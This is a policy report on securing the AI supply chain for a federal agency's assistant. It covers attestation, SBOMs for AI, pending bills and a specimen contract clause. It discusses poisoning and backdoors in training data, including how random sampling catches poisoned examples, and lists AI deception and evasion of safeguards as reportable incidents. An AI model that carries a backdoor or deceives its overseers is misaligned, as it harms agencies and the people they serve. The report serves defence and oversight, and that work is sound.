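AIBoMGen's records are only as trustworthy as the company running the platform. Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust that company. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded into this area and signs the result with a key derived from secrets built in during manufacture. A buyer who didn't trust the cloud company could check the signature to confirm that the approved training software had run. The same method could show a customer which version of a hosted model had answered a question.

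Vandendriessche and colleagues describe several prototypes. Atlas uses protected areas on Intel processors to record the steps in training and using a model. AICert uses a separate security chip to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights, but it supports fine-tuning only within one prepared software package.

Hardware attestation makes the buyer dependent on the chip's manufacturer instead. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's protected areas by observing side effects such as timing, and that specialised hardware adds cost and ties users to one supplier. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody has yet made the technique work at the scale of the largest training runs. Even perfect hardware would only prove that the approved software had trained on a dataset with a certain hash, not that the dataset was free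 of poisoned data.

### The official documents

Of three NIST projects that bear directly on securing AI systems, only SP 800-218A is finished. It is the companion guidance on secure development that the 2023 order called for, and it goes beyond ordinary software guidance by recommending that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. NIST (2025) has suggested linking the guidance's practices to SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, "resources pending".

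NIST's second project, a set of control overlays for AI, is meant to provide the link to SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with added guidance. They would specify which controls an organisation should apply to a particular kind of AI system and how. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) sets out a planned series of reports, the fourth of which is for AI developers.

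NIST's progress on its control overlays has been slow, and it doesn't appear to have published a complete one. The project's running web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025), lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The main change since then came on 20 October, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order.

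The broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held working sessions on it in spring 2026. NIST's web page for the project, since renamed *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

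Work on SBOMs is further along. On 12 May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", co-written by CISA. The document lists 50 elements in seven groups, which cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. It says the elements "are not mandatory" and that an SBOM for AI can't secure a supply chain by itself. On 29 July, CISA published minimum elements for all software, written with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from other countries. That document has 17 data fields, including new ones for hashes and signatures, but adds none specific to AI.

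### Would two assessors agree?

A requirement is hard to enforce if two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same supplier. The table applies this test to one example for each document. The overlays and profile are unfinished, so their examples are existing provisions in the frameworks they build on, SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework.

| Document | Example | Would assessors agree? |
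|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Check training data for signs of poisoning | Probably not, because it sets no test or pass mark |
| Control overlays | Keep provenance records for the components the organisation selects | Only once an overlay says which components to include |
| Cyber AI Profile | Know your suppliers and rank them by importance | Yes on whether a ranking exists, perhaps not on whether it is right |
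| G7 minimum elements | "The hash over the dataset file" | Yes, if the dataset is a fixed file |
| CISA minimum elements | "Each software version or update should have an associated SBOM" | Yes for delivered software, less clearly for a hosted service that changes many times a day |

Assessors would agree most easily about hashes and lists, which establish identity. Poisoning is a more dangerous problem, but assessors might disagree about what the instruction to look for it requires. One might accept a simple filter for duplicate text while another expected a search for hidden triggers, and no existing test could settle the disagreement.

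Even the simpler requirements have loose wording. The G7 document's example of a model hash is "The hash of the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". Because of the "or", a supplier could hash a small settings file, leave out the weights and argue that it had complied. An author without access to the file may enter "unknown". The element for dataset provenance covers sources, collection methods, processing and labelling, but doesn't specify how much detail to give, so one assessor might accept "web crawl, filtered" while another might want the addresses and dates of the pages.

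CISA's general document has a more basic problem for AI. It allows an SBOM to omit "non-code files" and defines a component's hash in terms of an "executable" file. Weights and training data are arguably neither code nor executable, so a supplier could omit them and still claim to meet the minimum. That would contradict CISA's earlier view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) quotes CISA's 2023 statement that AI models and their dependencies, "including data", belong in SBOMs. CISA's 2026 document refers readers to the G7 elements for AI, but a contract that cites only CISA's general minimum might not get the contracting agency a hash of the assistant's weights.

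CISA's minimum elements for an SBOM also don't cover checking whether it is accurate and complete. CISA suggests that buyers use tools that analyse the finished program to find unlisted components. This can work for code libraries, which often leave recognisable traces in a program. It wouldn't work for training data, because nobody can reconstruct a dataset from the model's weights and compare it with the supplier's list.

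## How could enforceable requirements be written?

The benefits office could write enforceable security terms into its next contract without waiting for Congress. They could cover who supplied each part of the assistant, whether anyone had altered its files, and how soon the contractor must report a problem. A promise that the model has no backdoor would be unenforceable, because no test could show whether the contractor had kept it. Requirements that apply to more than one contract need a regulation or a new law, and the main bills were still pending in early December 2026.

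### What a requirement needs

"The contractor shall keep its AI secure" sounds strict, but two assessors could disagree about almost every word of it. An enforceable requirement has to settle eight things:

| Element | Too vague to enforce | Specific enough to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Defined object | "The AI system" | The model weights, fine-tuning examples, search index and software libraries |
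| Named duty-holder | "All parties" | The company that signs the contract |
| Testable condition | "Model files are secure" | Each model file matches the hash on a signed list |
| Evidence | "Documentation on request" | The signed list, delivered before each release |
| Qualified assessor | "An independent expert" | Someone the agency chooses, who had no part in building the system and has passed a practical test |
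| Incident reporting | "Prompt notice" | Notice within 72 hours of discovering an unauthorised change |
| Consequence | "Appropriate action" | The agency suspends the release and withholds payment for it |
| Way to update it | "As technology evolves" | A review of the technical terms every 12 months |

If one element is missing, the others can become ineffective. A large fine achieves little if nobody can tell whether a company broke the rule, and an expert auditor can't help much if the rule contains nothing measurable. For AI, the testable condition is the hardest element to supply.

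### How four existing measures compare

The table uses the list to assess how well four federal measures could be enforced against a private company. This is a hard standard for an executive order addressed to agencies to meet.

| Element | Executive Order 14409 | The Accord | Section 1513 | Justice Department data rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined object | Partly: the threshold is classified | Partly: covers models, not their suppliers | Yes | Yes |
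| Named duty-holder | Agencies only | Yes: six companies | Yes: defence contractors, once rules exist | Yes: US persons |
| Testable condition | Partly: a secret benchmark | No: each company sets its own standards | Not yet | Mostly: numerical thresholds |
| Evidence | Only what developers volunteer | Partly: audits that may stay private | Not yet | Yes: records and yearly audits |
| Qualified assessor | Yes: NSA | Partly: an outside auditor with no set qualifications | Not yet | Partly: an independent auditor who reports to the company |
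| Incident reporting | No | No duty to tell the government | Not yet | Partly: rejected offers, not data breaches |
| Consequence | None for companies | None | Not yet | Yes: civil and criminal penalties |
| Way to update it | A new order | Partly: companies meet to revise standards | Yes: new contract rules | Yes: an amended regulation |

The data rule is the most enforceable of the four measures because it regulates things people can count, such as the number of patients in a dataset or the share of a company that a Chinese owner holds. But it doesn't address tampering, which is the hardest problem for a buyer to detect.

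Section 1513 could eventually do well on every criterion, but that depends on the rules the Department of Defense writes. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the department's duty to weigh security against delay with a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They suggest that Congress may have to press the department to give security serious weight.

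A neighbouring provision, section 1533, may supply some of the missing tests. It requires a Pentagon team to finish a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, "major" excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year, although some of the most powerful systems may have only a handful. The first assessments will also come two years after the law passed, and by then the department will probably have replaced many of the models it was using when the law passed.

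### Which legal route would work best?

The government has four main ways to impose a requirement on a company.

| Route | Whom it reaches | How fast it works | How easily it is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing clause | Companies that sell to the government, and suppliers to whom they pass the terms | Weeks for one contract, often years for a general rule | An agency can leave it out of the next contract |
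| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Anyone with relevant information, but only to collect it | Under three months in 2023–24 | A president can stop at once, and the power lapses unless Congress renews it |
| Emergency economic powers | People under US jurisdiction, in dealings with a foreign interest | About 13 months for the data rule | A president can end the emergency, and courts can narrow the power |
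| New statute | Nearly anyone in the United States | Often years, plus time to write regulations | Congress has to repeal it, or a court has to strike it down |

A purchasing clause suits the benefits office best because OMB already lets agencies ask for a software bill of materials, and the contractor agrees to the terms by signing. The clause can't bind the developer that published the base model, but it can control how the contractor uses that model. It may also help private customers, since a company that builds a record-keeping system for a federal contract has little reason to switch it off for its other customers.

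Section 705 would be better for finding out how widespread a problem is. Commerce could ask large developers how they screen training data, for example, and use the answers to decide whether a rule is necessary. Emergency powers might allow the government to restrict training data bought from suppliers under Chinese control, although the exemption for informational materials could limit such restrictions.

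Only a statute could impose a permanent duty on a developer that sells nothing to the government. Few bills pass, so many AI proposals end up as amendments to the annual defence authorization act, one of the few that Congress passes every year. Bills that do pass may leave the details to an agency, as section 1513 did.

### A bill of materials for Pentagon AI

On 25 June 2026, Representative Janelle Bynum of Oregon filed an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would bar the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor first submitted an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to be able to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

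The document would have to be machine-readable and cover three subjects:

- software, including each model's supplier, origin, lineage and "integrity reference", along with every library it depends on directly or indirectly
- data, including the datasets used for training and the sources a model reads while it works
- hardware, including chips, storage, networks and cloud regions

The list would also describe what each AI agent can read, write and execute. After an attack like the LiteLLM compromise, the Pentagon could search these lists for the malicious version and know within two days which contractors to call. A company that didn't submit a list would not get a contract.

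The amendment's drafting has several weaknesses. It covers "goods or services that utilize artificial intelligence", however minor the use, so a company that repairs trucks might have to list the training data of the program that schedules its mechanics. For each dataset, the contractor must give twelve facts, including its creator, lineage and country of origin. A base model trained on 40 datasets would need 480 entries, and a contractor that had downloaded the model might know none of them. The amendment has no provision for answering "unknown", so that contractor would have to guess, drop the model or lose the sale.

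The amendment also doesn't assign anyone to check the lists. It doesn't define "integrity reference", which presumably means a hash, and it sets no deadline for the main change to the contract rules. A separate part gives the department 180 days to apply its existing SBOM policies to the software underlying AI systems. It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment; a member can file one without the House ever voting on it.

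### Reporting stolen weights and poisoned data

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026. Section 5 would require a reporting clause in contracts with companies that provide frontier models to the Pentagon. The Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier.

| What the contractor discovers | Time to make a first report |
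|---|---|
| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them | 72 hours |
| A foreign adversary's attempt to get at sensitive AI information or systems | 72 hours |
| A supply-chain compromise that could reasonably affect the model | 72 hours |
| Poisoned or altered training data, search collections, safety filters or update systems | 72 hours |
| A serious vulnerability or backdoor | 7 days |
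| Worrying new behaviour, such as deception or evasion of safeguards | 7 days |

This is a better trigger than the one in California's and New York's laws, which count a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed. Under S. 4656 the developer would report a theft whether or not anyone was hurt. The Pentagon would pass the report to NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. The fourth category would also cover tampering with a search index like the assistant's.

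Some of the bill's timing needs work. The 72-hour category for theft includes "credible evidence" of attempts, and a leading developer may see attempted break-ins every day. A vulnerability that could lead to theft fits both the 72-hour and seven-day categories. The bill lets the Secretary add other kinds of incident but gives no deadline for reporting them. New contracts would need the clause starting 30 days after enactment, but the guidance explaining it wouldn't be due until 90 days after.

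A larger problem is that the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers poisoned data. A developer that never looks has nothing to report, and section 5 doesn't require it to look. Also requiring a minimum level of monitoring would remove the advantage of not looking. Section 5 sets no penalty of its own, so the Pentagon would rely on ordinary contract remedies.

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a narrower bill in October. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would again have 72 hours to report incidents such as stolen weights, and seven days to report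 serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour.

The 90-day certification is the bill's most useful addition. A company that has to sign a new statement four times a year can't easily let the description of its security go out of date, and a knowingly false statement may expose it to a fraud claim. The $100 million threshold spares small firms, but it also exempts small labelling firms that could poison a large developer's data. Both bills cover suppliers indirectly at best, through the large contractor's own reports.

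S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on the day Gillibrand introduced it. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

### What will the fiscal 2027 defence act contain?

Congress had not passed a final defence authorization act for fiscal 2027 by 6 December 2026, so nobody could yet rely on its terms. By mid-October, the full House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

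According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, its version would have the Pentagon write security standards for AI agents, keep a central record of incidents involving autonomous weapons and AI, and offer grants to help small contractors pay for CMMC Level 2 certification. The grants could still be useful while the Pentagon's outside assessments are suspended, because some large contractors require certificates from their own suppliers.

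The standards for agents could matter more in the long run, because limiting an agent's permissions also limits what a backdoor can do. But standards for the department's own agents would apply to suppliers only if the department also put them into contracts. Basumallik and colleagues add that the two chambers' drafts dealt with reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. They also note that the act could include another provision to override state AI laws, like the one negotiators dropped from the previous year's act shortly before it passed. Depending on its wording, such a provision could remove California's requirement that developers describe how they protect their weights.

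The act also looked likely to include new export controls on chips. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three bills aimed at China, and the Chinese government objected. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

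### Can a chip prove where it is?

Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, is meant to help find smuggled chips. As introduced in 2025, it would require controlled AI chips to be equipped, before export, with a way to verify their location. It would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a built-in secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away.

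A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because a chip in the right building may respond late when its network is busy. An inspector would need several servers and repeated measurements before suspecting smuggling. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, and then the only evidence would be that it had stopped answering.

A location check is unusually well designed as a legal requirement because it has a defined object, a named exporter and a measurable condition. But it protects American technology from diversion and does little for an American buyer. The benefits office already knows roughly where its cloud company's chips are. It would like to know whether anyone has tampered with their firmware, which a timing test doesn't reveal. The check also adds a function that outsiders can contact remotely, which attackers could exploit if the manufacturer built it badly.

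### How the cyber-incident reporting rule treats AI

A separate law could require reports from companies with no defence contract. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 required CISA to write a rule making operators of critical infrastructure report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for a final rule. It is unclear whether the agency has issued one since.

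The proposal treats an AI system like any other information system. A company would have to report a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a break-in that came through a supplier. The proposal covers larger companies in critical industries and companies of any size that knowingly provide information technology to the federal government, so it would probably cover both a leading AI developer and the assistant's contractor.

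This general wording covers some AI incidents well. Copying a developer's model weights after breaking into its network would be a serious loss of confidentiality, and using malicious code in a software library to reach the contractor's servers would be a break-in through the supply chain. The wording is much harder to apply to poisoned web pages, because the developer collects the pages itself, without anyone entering its network, and the damage may not appear for months. Distillation through a paid account may not qualify either, because the customer receives only what the service is meant to provide.

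CISA could keep one reporting rule for all technology and add AI examples to its guidance. That would be simpler for companies than a second reporting system, and the examples would settle whether altered model weights or a poisoned dataset count as a loss of integrity.

### Who should check the work?

The Accord requires each company to hire an outside auditor but doesn't define who qualifies. In November 2026, people in the auditing business called for rules in two commentaries. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both meet this requirement with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree on a scope that left out the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the auditors' work.

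The second commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adds that careful auditors lose business to careless ones if buyers can't tell them apart, so rules would protect careful auditors as well as the public.

Both commentaries come from people whose industry would gain from such rules. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. A rule that only accredited firms may audit AI would bring those firms customers and keep out new competitors, possibly including university researchers who know more about backdoors than accountants do. Desai acknowledges that a very expensive process would exclude smaller developers.

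Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Financial auditing had the same conflict, since companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from designing the financial systems of the companies they audited. Few people now argue that auditors of public companies should set all their own rules.

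But accreditation works best when the profession already knows how to do the test. An accredited firm can check who has access to weights, but its reputation might lead readers to think it had also ruled out backdoors. Desai mentions a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. A company that updates its agent weekly would release about 13 versions between tests, so even a good result would quickly go out of date.

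The supply of assessors limits how many systems can be assessed. CMMC ran short of assessors even though its standard was years old, and fewer people can examine training data than can check password settings. A sensible rule would require outside assessors first for the most dangerous or most widely used systems.

Agencies could also qualify assessors based more on skill than on credentials. An agency could give each candidate a practice system with a few altered files, mislabelled examples and missing records, and approve those who identified the faults. That would let a small specialist firm compete with a large one. The agency would also learn which faults no candidate finds, so it could avoid writing requirements that no assessor can check.

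### A specimen clause for the benefits office

The following terms are an illustration for the case-file assistant. They use checks that exist today.

1. "The system" means the base model, the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuning examples, the search index, the software libraries and the hosting service.
2. The contractor is responsible for these terms. It must pass terms 4 and 7 on to any company it pays to label data or alter a model, and tell the agency where its hosting agreement falls short of them.
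3. Before each release, the contractor must deliver a signed, machine-readable AIBOM giving the supplier, version and SHA-256 hash of each model, dataset and library. It must mark missing information "unknown" or "withheld" and explain why. It must also keep a log of changes to the search index.
4. Whenever the fine-tuning examples change, a person with no tie to the labelling firm must check 1,200 of them chosen at random, or all of them if there are fewer.
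5. The contractor must set up the system to refuse any model file whose hash doesn't match the AIBOM.
6. If the origin of a model's training data is unknown, or withheld and not examined by an assessor, the system may only find and summarise passages. It may not recommend decisions or send commands to other systems. The agency's security officer may grant a written exception for up to 12 months.
7. The contractor must tell the agency within 72 hours of discovering, or having good reason to suspect, theft, unauthorised alteration or poisoning of any part of the system, whether or not it has caused harm.
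8. The agency may send an assessor who had no part in building or selling the system and has passed the agency's practical test. The assessor may repeat any check and examine withheld records in confidence.
9. If the contractor breaks a term, the agency may suspend the system and withhold payment for the affected release until the contractor fixes the problem. The contractor isn't in breach merely because a component that it recorded and checked honestly turns out to be poisoned.
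10. The agency reviews the technical terms every 12 months. Changes apply when the contract is renewed, or earlier if both sides agree.

The exemption in term 9 encourages the contractor to report problems. Without it, a contractor that discovered poisoned examples would risk its payment by telling the agency.

The number in term 4 comes from a short calculation. Suppose a labelling firm has poisoned 250 of 100,000 examples, or 0.25%. Each randomly chosen example has a 99.75% chance of being clean, so the chance that 1,200 checks miss every poisoned one is:

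0.9975¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The checker therefore has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. If the firm had poisoned only 50 examples, the chance would fall to about 45%. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises a poisoned example on sight, which is reasonable for a wrong answer about a case file but not for an example written to look correct.

Random checks don't work for the base model's training data. In the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the text. If the other documents were of similar length, someone would have to read nearly 1.9 million of them for the same 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. The clause therefore requires direct checks of fine-tuning examples but limits what a system with an unexamined base model may do.

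### Testing the clause on three contractors

Suppose first that an honest company with ten employees spends 60 hours setting up the records, fine-tunes the model twice a year and makes 24 releases. Checking 1,200 examples for each round of fine-tuning, at one minute per example, takes 40 hours a year. An hour of record-keeping for each release adds 24. The first year's total is 124 hours, or $12,400 at $100 an hour. These figures are assumptions, but a small company could manage this much work and include the cost in its price.

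In return, the company can quickly tell the agency whether a newly discovered malicious library affects the assistant. If the company makes a mistake in the AIBOM, it corrects the entry and receives its payment.

The second contractor uses a base model whose developer has never disclosed its training data. The contractor writes "unknown" in the AIBOM and can still sell the assistant as a search tool. If the office wants the assistant to recommend whose benefits to stop, the security officer has to accept the risk in writing and reconsider that decision within a year. The House amendment on bills of materials would not give a defence contractor in this position that option.

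Exceptions could become routine, because many useful models have incomplete records and a busy officer might approve each request with the same paragraph. An agency could at least expose this pattern by sending its inspector general a count of current exceptions each year. A contractor might also write "unknown" when it doesn't want to disclose what it knows. If an assessor then found the missing records in the contractor's files, they would be evidence of a false statement.

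In the third case, the model is poisoned but every signature is valid. If the labelling firm put 250 bad answers among 10,000 fine-tuning examples, the checks in term 4 would almost certainly expose them before release. If the poison was already in the downloaded base model, the assistant would pass every check in the clause. Term 6 would stop the assistant from sending commands or recommending decisions, but the assistant could still leave a damaging document out of a summary, and the caseworker might not notice.

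Once someone discovered the poisoning, the contractor would have 72 hours to report it, and the AIBOM would help other agencies find the same model. The clause would therefore limit the harm without preventing it. To reduce the risk further, the office could have staff read the full file in a random sample of cases and compare it with the assistant's summary.

### Objections to stricter requirements

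Cost is the most common complaint, and the Pentagon cited cost when it suspended CMMC's outside assessments. The specimen clause is cheaper partly because it covers one product instead of all of a company's computers. Costs would rise if every agency wrote its own version. A standard government-wide text would help limit them, with stricter terms only for systems that make important decisions or can act on their own.

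Officials who share Hegseth's view would object more to delay. Most of the clause need not cause much delay, since software can produce an AIBOM and compare hashes automatically, and the 20-hour check applies only when the examples change. But delaying an urgent security fix while someone corrected a record would leave a known flaw open, so an agency might allow emergency releases with the AIBOM due a day later. The exception should still require the hash check, because attackers can disguise malware as an urgent update.

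Critics were partly right that the old attestation forms produced paperwork without security, and an AIBOM that nobody reads would be no better. Terms 4, 5 and 6 partly address this problem because they change what the system does or who examines it. An agency with no staff to read AIBOMs would do better to keep those three terms and drop some of the record-keeping.

The clause doesn't bind open-source developers, but it could still harm them. Contractors could send volunteers long questionnaires, or avoid their work and buy from a large company with a compliance department. Term 6 reduces the second risk by treating "withheld" the same as "unknown" until an assessor has seen the records. Otherwise a secretive company would have an advantage over an open project that admitted what it didn't know. Contractors that need better records from a volunteer project could pay someone to produce them.

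A detailed inventory can also help attackers by showing them which old libraries a system still uses. The House amendment increases this risk unnecessarily by including an AI system's credentials and safety filter settings in its list of contents, though it also calls for strict access controls on the stored documents. An agency can trace a bad component from its name, version and hash, so the specimen clause leaves passwords and filter settings out of the AIBOM. The agency should also keep the AIBOMs private and encrypted, because a collection covering hundreds of federal systems would be worth stealing.
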